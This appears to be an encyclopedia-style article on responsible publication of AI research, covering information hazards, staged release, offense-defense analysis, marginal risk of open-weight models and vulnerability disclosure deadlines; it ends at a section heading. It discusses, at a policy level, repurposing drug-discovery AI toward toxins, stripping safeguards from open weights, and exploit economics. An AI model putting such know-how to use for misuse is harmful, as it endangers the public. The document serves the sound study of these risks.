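# Norms for responsible publication of AI research

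## What publishing an AI result involves and what can be held back

Norms for responsible publication are the rules and habits that guide researchers when publishing a result might help someone do harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), the result may be a program that imitates a person's voice, a model that designs proteins, or a trick that gets a chatbot to answer questions its makers trained it to refuse. The researchers can publish everything, leave something out, delay publication, share the work with a few colleagues, or keep it to themselves. Biologists and computer security specialists already had procedures for such cases when AI researchers began to argue about them around 2018.

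Formal rules are still scarce. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) found no legally binding requirements and no standard framework for reducing misuse of AI models trained on biological data. It cites an analysis of more than 1,100 such models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of them.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

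Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A well-known AI case comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose AI software for finding new drugs proposes molecules and scores them, normally marking down any that look toxic. For a security conference, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues turned the software toward toxic molecules, an experiment they described in 2022 in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac and with open data, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Nobody synthesised the molecules, so nobody knows how poisonous the new ones are. But the experiment showed that someone can redirect a system for designing medicines with little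 more than a change of sign in its goal, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, points out.

Much of AI is dual-use. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. For instance, a program that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who use them to break in. Knowing that a project is dual-use is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish it. The decision depends on what readers would learn and who those readers are.

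In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission, may be enough for a capable reader. Drawing attention to something already public can also add to the danger, because an attacker has countless possible ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

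A recent AI example is *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which uses public databases to trace how developers build AI models into their software after others have flagged those models as insecure. Compiling this public information can help defenders write tools that catch the risky patterns, but it can also help attackers find targets, as the researchers acknowledge.

Secrecy can draw attention too. An adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who announces a dangerous result but withholds the details still reveals that there is something to find.

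### The parts of a publication

An AI researcher can publish as little as the claim that something is possible. A fuller publication adds the method, the code, the training data, the model's weights or a finished tool, and each addition saves someone who wants to misuse the result a different piece of work.

Announcing a result without explaining how it was achieved can still remove others' doubt about whether the work is worth attempting. Bostrom observed that others are more likely to succeed in building a nuclear bomb once someone has demonstrated one. The same applies to smaller projects. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, describe a hypothetical scammer who sees a use for voice cloning but must first persuade a superior that it is worth the money. A convincing demonstration from a respected laboratory would persuade the superior.

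A description of the method tells a skilled reader what to build. It can range from a vague summary to pseudocode, which lists a program's steps but can't be run. Publishing the code saves the reader from having to write it, though researchers often leave out the settings that make it work well. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues noted that people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Turning a paper into a program has become easier since, and researchers now build AI systems, such as *ReproAgent* (2026), to do it automatically. Withholding code while publishing a detailed paper probably protects less than it used to.

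Data matters because a model is good at what its training data covered. Hanke and colleagues report that biological models do worse at virus-related tasks, such as predicting the effect of mutations, when their developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. Further training on such data improves them again. A sensitive dataset may therefore be the one thing that someone with a capable model still lacks.

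The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines without training it from scratch, and the developer cannot see what they do. Users can also remove safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But one such attacker can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others.

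A finished tool takes almost no skill or effort to use, so it helps people with little technical ability and people whose wish to do harm is too weak for them to have bothered otherwise. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of artificial photographs of faces. Researchers could make fairly good ones for well over a year before websites let anyone generate a face instantly. Until then, people creating fake accounts often used photographs of real people, which an image search could expose. By contrast, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of such a product made harmful use vastly less likely.

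In general, the less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reach the same result. Brundage and colleagues drew this relationship as a simple slope and noted that withholding also slows honest researchers. A researcher cannot always judge the risk of one part by itself, because two pieces of work that each look harmless may be dangerous in combination. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem.

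### Choosing what, when and with whom

Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed that researchers consider the content, timing and distribution of a release separately, instead of only choosing whether to release.

Content means the parts just described, each of which a team can publish in a fuller or more limited form. It can include more or less detail in a paper, release a small dataset instead of a large one, or release a model that is hard to adapt to new purposes. It can also decide how much to write about harmful uses.

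A team can release a result immediately or set a later date that gives others time to prepare defences. It can also leave the date open and either review the risk regularly, for example every two months, or wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technique. In a staged release, the team releases increasingly powerful versions over time.

A team can release a result fully to the public, with or without a press campaign, or share it only within a circle of researchers who trust one another. Between these extremes, the team might consider requests one at a time, or an outside body might vet people once and clear them for everything at a given level of risk.

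Researchers can combine these choices, and by 2019 some already did. The Face2Face team published its technique but not its code. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone someone's voice from a recording without their consent. Synthesia, a synthetic media company, worked only with clients it had vetted closely.

Developers can offer several levels of access to a trained model, from closed to open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of each. Google kept its Flamingo model private. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's programs send requests to a model on the company's computers. OpenAI also let users adjust GPT-5 through an API. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone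 download the weights of Llama 4 and R1. Developers who want full openness also release the training data and code and don't restrict how the model is used.

Tse and colleagues note that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. Ovadya and Whittlestone had made a similar point about technology in general, using the term "access ratchet" to mean that a capability becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved profitable to criminals.

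### Why openness became the default

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton counted the open sharing of findings among the norms of science, and machine learning researchers have built it into their routines, as Navaie (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. They compare their systems on public tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of images. NeurIPS, a leading conference, set up a reproducibility programme that calls for code, data and settings. The commitment to openness is strong enough that the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* faced a backlash because its articles were not free to read, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

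Publication lets outsiders check results by rerunning experiments, looking for bugs and biases, and comparing a developer's claims about a model with what the model does. Some of this work requires access to the model's internals. Researchers who study how a model computes its answers, for example, often need its weights.

Publishing a result lets other people check it, but they do not always do so. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave acceptably, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers and only one person coding them, the study can't support a precise estimate, but it suggests that such checks are not routine.

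Openness also lets people reuse each other's work, including people who could never have paid for it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for a developer of open models, describe several benefits. A small laboratory can start from a model that a large company spent a great deal to train. A hospital could run one on site, so patient records never leave the building. Speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. When more people can study and modify AI systems, a few companies and countries have less control over how the technology develops.

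Complete openness was never the default in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that few researchers always published systems that others could simply run, and that many left out models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication. Researchers withheld these more often for practical or commercial reasons than for ethical ones. The new question was whether the risk of misuse should also affect what they released.

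### How the question reached AI researchers

In February 2018, a report by Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding, or not publish it at all, because AI could be misused. The report grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford a year earlier, and its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI company OpenAI, among other places. Most of the report describes attacks that AI might make cheaper or newly possible within about five years, such as personalised phishing emails on a mass scale.

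Brundage and colleagues suggested options rather than a fixed policy. Researchers might assess the risks of certain kinds of work before publication, as people in biotechnology and computer security already did. Trusted organisations might share dangerous results only among themselves. Companies might let customers use a system without giving them access to its inner workings, as developers have since done with many of their strongest models. Brundage and colleagues repeatedly acknowledged that openness benefits the field, and they warned against citing misuse as an excuse when the real motive is commercial. Some people at the workshop thought that the concentration of AI in a few organisations was the greatest danger.

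Later that year, experts disagreed in the press about whether to withhold potentially harmful research, as in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued that researchers should publish such work with a discussion of technologies or policies that could limit the damage. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had both contributed to the 2018 report, favoured withholding in rare cases. Scharre gave the example of a harmful finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Clark accepted that selective openness would slow research but thought it was worth doing anyway.

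The argument intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI did not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to explain why reasonable people disagreed so strongly. They noticed that the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI contained both a principle in favour of restricting access to dangerous work and a principle that AI research should stay open to all. A few people may value openness so highly that they reject any restriction, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disputes stem from different beliefs about how the world works.

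People disagree about which harm is larger. Criminals or governments may misuse what researchers publish, but if researchers publish less, a few wealthy groups gain more control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda for safety research, acknowledges that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate power or hinder open science.

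They also disagreed about how soon much more powerful systems would arrive. Anyone who expected such systems soon had reason to build careful procedures early, even if the systems of 2019 did not need them, but anyone who thought they were far off could reasonably wait. This disagreement is now outdated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because new models had set off early warnings, or because the developers could not rule out that further tests would show dangerous capabilities.

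The remaining disagreement is about whether holding back works. Sceptics in 2019 argued that if enough people want a technology, another group will develop and release it anyway. Ovadya and Whittlestone added that research often advances in steps so small that nobody can say which one was dangerous. Others replied that even a delay is useful if defenders use it well, as software makers do when they repair a flaw before its discoverer announces it. The *Singapore Consensus* gives a rough measure of this delay for AI models, putting the best downloadable models only several months behind the best closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private may therefore gain only months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in the time.

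## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Defenders can do much more with a delay in some fields than in others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether a publication does more for people who want to misuse a technology or for people trying to stop them. The paper followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Researchers at the University of Washington, who had built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued much as security researchers do that attackers could easily build one anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws carry over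 to AI.

Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents and military instability, and the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth. A publication that makes misuse somewhat worse could therefore still be worthwhile.

### What attackers gain

A paper makes no difference to an attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers with the expertise and equipment might make the discovery themselves, and others might learn it from them. Where criminals trade techniques, one discovery may be enough to inform them all. A government that spreads disinformation may well employ people who can build a text generator without help. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk of publication by the most capable attacker, because many others have less talent and computing power.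 They add that various groups could rebuild a model from a paper, though very few people outside the field could have had the original idea.

To benefit from a paper, attackers must also be able to understand and apply it. Some never read research or would not understand it. A paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or it may be useless without a laboratory and years of training. Defensive work can help attackers too, since the published design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

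A publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on the knowledge published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If using the knowledge takes almost no skill, as with ready-made code for breaking into a program, the zone includes beginners.

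Different parts of a publication help different attackers. A new insight matters most to skilled attackers who could not quite have found it themselves, while code and model weights matter more to attackers with less skill or money.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but is worth more if it reveals a previously unknown weakness in a system that has many hidden ones. In AI, the defenders are often large technology companies with many researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such companies were sometimes the most likely to make the discovery on their own, in which case they learn little from its publication.

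The benefit of publication also depends on how many people start working on a solution once they know about the problem, and academic incentives may not encourage them to. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack papers are easier to publish, because a surprising failure in a trusted system makes a clear story. A defence paper has to claim that a method withstands every attack tried so far, and the next attack may overturn that claim. Publishing a new attack on an AI system might therefore lead to more attack papers than repairs.

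A solution may not exist, even if enough people work on finding one. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence.

Finally, someone has to spread the solution. A website's owner can change its code for every user at once, but replacing hardware or changing habits requires many people to act, and some of them will not.

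### Software bugs, pathogens and master keys

Nearly all these factors favor publishing software flaws, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. New flaws are also easier to find than new scientific results, so an attacker may well find the same one anyway.

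There may be no defence against a pathogen. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example. If scientists explain how to make a virus that nobody can vaccinate against or treat, they help attackers and give defenders little they can use. The balance could favour publication if an effective treatment were likely to follow soon.

Many hotels and apartment buildings use locks that a single master key can open. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out the master key from any one ordinary key. The obvious fix was to stop using master keys, but building owners would have had to give up a useful feature and replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this as a culture clash between two professions with different habits of disclosure, in which one profession's habits did not suit the other's problem.

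They think AI misuse often resembles the lock more than the software bug, because AI can imitate people and so exploit the way they deal with each other. Criminals had already used artificial speech to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. Recognising a colleague by voice is a useful, deeply ingrained habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging real ones. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. When Grover's makers filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

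Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied their reasoning to model weights and tentatively reached a similar view. Both rest on argument and examples rather than counts of attacks. The conclusion also fits some AI research less well. If an AI system finds flaws in software, for instance, developers can still patch them.

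Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a line of research rather than a single paper. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because users could not easily steer what it wrote. Later models, including Grover, began to remove that limitation by accepting instructions such as an article's title.

### A worked illustration

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how counterfactual possession and defence trade off. Suppose that N attackers could use a certain method if they had it, and that each would carry out one attack. If the researchers withhold it, a share q of the attackers get it anyway, so there are qN attacks. If the researchers publish it, all N attackers have it, but defenders also build protections that they would not have built otherwise. These stop a share D of the attacks and leave (1 − D)N. Publication lowers misuse only if (1 − D)N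 is smaller than qN, which means:

D > 1 − q

If there are 100 potential attackers and q = 0.9, withholding the method leads to 90 attacks. Publishing it could lead to 100, so publication reduces misuse if the new defences stop more than 10 of them. If q = 0.1, withholding leads to only 10 attacks, and the defences must stop more than 90. A defence that stops half of all attacks would leave 50 after publication, which is fewer than the 90 in the first case but more than the 10 in the second. Two researchers who agree about how good the defence is could therefore still disagree about publishing if their estimates of q differ.

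In the model, the number of capable attackers is fixed, but publishing a tool rather than a description increases it. Suppose the tool lets 200 more people attack. Even with q = 0.9 among the original 100, the defences must now stop more than 70% of attacks instead of 10%.

The model also omits time. An attacker may act on a paper within days while a defence takes years, so publication can raise misuse at first and lower it later. The model counts every attack as equally harmful, although one attack with a pathogen could do more damage than thousands of fraudulent phone calls. Finally, q and D are not independent in practice. If attackers can easily find a method, defenders probably can too, in which case publication adds few defences they would not have built anyway.

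### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group is about to publish the same thing. If that is true, q is close to 1 and withholding achieves almost nothing. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to make a similar point, that partial publication was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside the argument that someone else will publish anyway, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Five laboratories might each be able to produce a dangerous method, and each prefer that nobody publish it. If every laboratory expects another to publish, all five may do so, which makes the prediction come true and lets each truthfully say that its own paper made little difference. Researchers' norms do not change what an attacker can work out alone, which is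 a good reason to count attackers' independent discovery in q and leave out publication by colleagues.

The best reply is that a researcher decides only for one group. If a rival will publish the method next month regardless, withholding it protects people for a month at most. The more careful group also gives up the chance to publish first, perhaps with a detector or a warning to the people at risk. A researcher who acts as though their choice bound everyone could therefore make things worse for the people the rule is meant to protect.

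The argument that a rival will publish anyway is convincing when the rival is nearly certain to publish and nobody can influence that. Researchers, especially those who want to publish, can easily overestimate the certainty and underestimate their influence. Someone who knows a rival well enough to predict its plans may also know it well enough to propose a joint delay. Even if the rival is certain to publish, that only justifies releasing what the rival will release. A rival's plan to publish a paper, for example, doesn't justify releasing a finished tool as well.

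AI companies have put a version of the argument into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because the added risk from Anthropic would be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause, but it also required OpenAI to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

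These clauses concern safeguards, but Williams and colleagues' objections apply to publications too. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues judged the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They compare the situation to that of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

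### Marginal risk and open-weight models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already pose. For example, a model adds little risk by explaining a piece of biology that Wikipedia also explains.

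Kapoor and colleagues estimate marginal risk in six steps. They begin by identifying a specific threat and the people who might carry it out. They then ask how much of this harm already happens without open models and what protects people from it now. Next, they look for evidence that open models make the harm worse and consider how easily people could defend against the added harm. Finally, they state the uncertainties and assumptions.

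They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. The six studies could still be correct, but none could show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

Their preliminary analysis reached opposite results for two threats, a difference that a general argument about whether open weights are dangerous would not have shown. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI to find and patch the same flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and good defences were hard to find.

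Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept all of this reasoning. They exclude both the rival's forthcoming paper and the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature. The second exclusion seems too strict for a single case, since withholding something that anyone can already look up protects nobody. It makes more sense for a long series of publications, each adding a little to the one before.

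Critics of marginal risk have concentrated on how small increases accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness, but said that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of total risk. Otherwise, many small increases could add up to a dangerous one without anyone noticing. If, for example, each new model raised the risk of some attack by 5% over the previous model, the risk would double after fifteen releases, although no developer would have reported an increase of more than 5%.

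The result therefore depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, for example one with the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. It found that developers did not consistently say which they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that an available closed model is a poor justification for releasing open weights, because a company can quickly withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can undo an open release.

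OpenAI used a marginal-risk test for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) first trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security, as a determined attacker might. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, so they concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little harm. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse harmful requests, as an upper estimate of what attackers could get out of the public version. If attackers could get much less, the comparison with o3 makes the added risk look smaller than it was.

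Few developers test their open-weight models this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluation, and most met none. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. They also point out that a comparison on the day of release isn't conclusive, because users may later retrain the model or find new ways around its safeguards. More than two years after the proposal by Kapoor and colleagues, many more people accept the idea of marginal risk than measure it.

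The 2024 judgement about software flaws also needs reconsidering, because it assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released only four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly half the cost.

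The gap may not keep shrinking. Two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the new Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly less capable at hacking than the latest closed models. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards.

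### How AI changes the chance of rediscovery

Attackers can also ask a capable model to work out a withheld result, which raises q. Tests in 2026 on harmless research give some idea of how much.

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven AI agents three hours for each of 40 recently solved mathematical problems. Without web access, the best agent proved 7. With web access, the best proved 27, mostly by finding the answer. Across all the runs with web access, 167 of 181 successes came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. On one problem posed by Paul Erdős, all 28 attempts without the live web failed, while 11 of 14 with it succeeded. Publication let these agents look up solutions to many problems they could not solve themselves.

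But the results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Yao and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, and three hours is short for a research problem. AI systems had also supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in the larger collection these 40 came from. Many of the solutions were therefore within reach of AI with a better model or more effort.

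Having the right idea is easier than proving it. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) showed models the titles and abstracts of the works a paper cited and asked them to guess what the paper proposed. Across 643 papers in six fields, single models guessed correctly 3.4% to 15.0% of the time. When four models reviewed each other's ideas and chose the best, the rate rose to between 22.9% and 41.6%, depending on the field. The rate was only a little lower for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization explains little of the success.

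A correct guess is far from a working method, and another AI model graded the guesses. The list of references is also a strong hint that an attacker might not have, although researchers who publish a redacted paper with its full list of references may be providing it.

Rediscovery is more likely when many people ask the same model the same question. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reported in July 2026 that a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in California had separately produced proofs with help from the same OpenAI model. People who look for software flaws see this regularly. After someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

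In the worked example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the share of attacks that new defences must stop from 90% to 60%. This weakens the case for withholding, but the case for publishing gains less, because defenders can also use AI to rediscover results, often with better models, and so D falls as q rises. If both sides would soon find the result by themselves, publishing it changes little.

AI also moves the Goldilocks zone, the range of skill at which attackers gain the most from a publication. The most capable attackers need a paper less, because a model can help them reach the result without it. Less capable attackers gain more from the paper, because a model can explain it and write the code. A publication that once mattered mainly to experts may now matter most to the much larger number of people with little training.

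## Delaying publication until a software flaw is fixed

The case for publishing software flaws is strong only if the software's maker has had time to repair them. Computer security researchers therefore follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker about a flaw privately and the public later, usually after a fixed deadline. This practice developed when flaws were hard to find. AI models now find thousands of them, and the people who repair them are struggling to keep up.

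### From private report to public details

The best-known rules belong to Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. The team sends the maker a detailed technical description of the flaw and a notice that the report will become public in 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a patch in time, Project Zero's "90+30" rule gives users another 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details.

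If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details. A maker that commits to releasing a patch within the next 14 days can get an extension, but the details still come out by day 120. For example, a patch on day 60 leads to publication on day 90, and a patch on day 100 leads to publication on day 120. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker says it will not fix the problem, Project Zero makes the report public. Google has made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that stayed private for 216 days.

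Before deadlines became common, researchers disagreed about who should choose the publication date. Many left it to the software's maker, since any publication before a patch exposes users to attack. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for this older arrangement, but the term now usually covers deadlines too.) Supporters of full disclosure instead published flaws immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to break in. They argued that publicity forced makers to hurry, while their opponents replied that it left users defenceless until a patch arrived.

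Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding flaws improved software too little to justify the drawbacks of disclosing them, according to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). The paper also describes a mathematical analysis by Arora, Telang and Xu, which concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a limited period of secrecy can push software makers to patch promptly.

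Nobody has settled how long that period should be. Google (2015) listed deadlines of 45 days at CERT, which coordinates responses to security problems, 90 days at Yahoo, and 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which collects reports of flaws from researchers. Gorenc (2022) announced in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* that ZDI was shortening its deadline for flaws left open by a faulty patch, to as little as 30 days for critical ones. Project Zero has adjusted its rule several times. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when the maker had fixed the flaw early, partly to encourage more thorough patches, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. It adopted 90+30 the following year.

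In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw report within about a week of making it. It gives the maker, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, but people remain exposed until the companies that build the chip into their devices send an update. Those companies learn from the early announcement to expect a patch.

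Willis called the announcement an alert rather than a blueprint for attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change. All complex software has flaws, so attackers used to learn very little from a product's name. The name may be more useful to someone who can have an AI model search that product for 90 days.

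### Whether deadlines speed repairs and publication brings attacks

By July 2025, software makers had met Google Project Zero's deadline for 95.5% of the flaws it reported, and it had published 95 flaws without a patch. One maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often. But these figures have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so a less famous researcher might get slower repairs.

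The economists Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied 2001–2003 records from CERT and the website SecurityFocus, and concluded that early disclosure leads software makers to release patches sooner. They also found that makers responded faster when CERT had disclosed the flaw. A 2016 post on The Shape of Code, a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws went unpatched, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching. Such a plot can mislead, because the flaws people publish immediately may differ from those they report privately.

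A later analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited also found that releasing an exploit before the patch did not make companies hurry but did give criminals a head start, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This is weaker evidence against deadlines than it may seem, because a deadline works through the threat of publication, and a maker that takes the threat seriously patches before anything comes out.

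Arora and colleagues studied what attackers do using 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that record whatever reaches them from the internet. They collected traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to the signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and most were public with one.

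Hacking rises and falls for many reasons, so Arora and colleagues compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes over the same period in attacks on secret ones. For an average flaw, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added 0.25, though this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between flaws, found that publication added only 0.11 attacks and that patched flaws were attacked slightly more than public ones without a patch. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there was none.

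A patch can help attackers because it shows them which code the maker changed, and therefore where the flaw was. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker's profit in a way that makes the trade-off clear:

profit = ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck

The attacker makes k attacks on computers chosen at random. A share n of all computers have the flaw, and a share θ of those have installed the patch. Each successful attack is worth ρ, each attempt costs c, and a working exploit has a one-off cost of C₀. Releasing a patch lowers C₀ at once, but θ rises only as people install it.

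Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at $1 each, that half of all computers have the flaw, and that each success is worth $10. Before the patch, the attacker would make $4,000 after paying for the attempts, so an exploit that costs $5,000 is not worth buying. Releasing the patch reveals the flaw, which lowers the cost of an exploit to $2,000. If only a fifth of affected users have installed the patch, the attacker makes $3,000 after paying for the attempts, or $1,000 after also paying for the exploit. Once four-fifths have installed it, the income only covers the attempts, so buying the exploit would lose money.

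The honeypot study is limited because only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and honeypots cannot detect an attack aimed at a particular organisation. Automatic updates may also protect users sooner today than in 2003. The study still gives good reason to treat the days after a patch as dangerous, but it is less clear whether keeping the details private during those days helps. Google Project Zero reports that attackers study patches and quickly work out the details, and it considers a public source code change usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw.

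### More flaws than maintainers can repair

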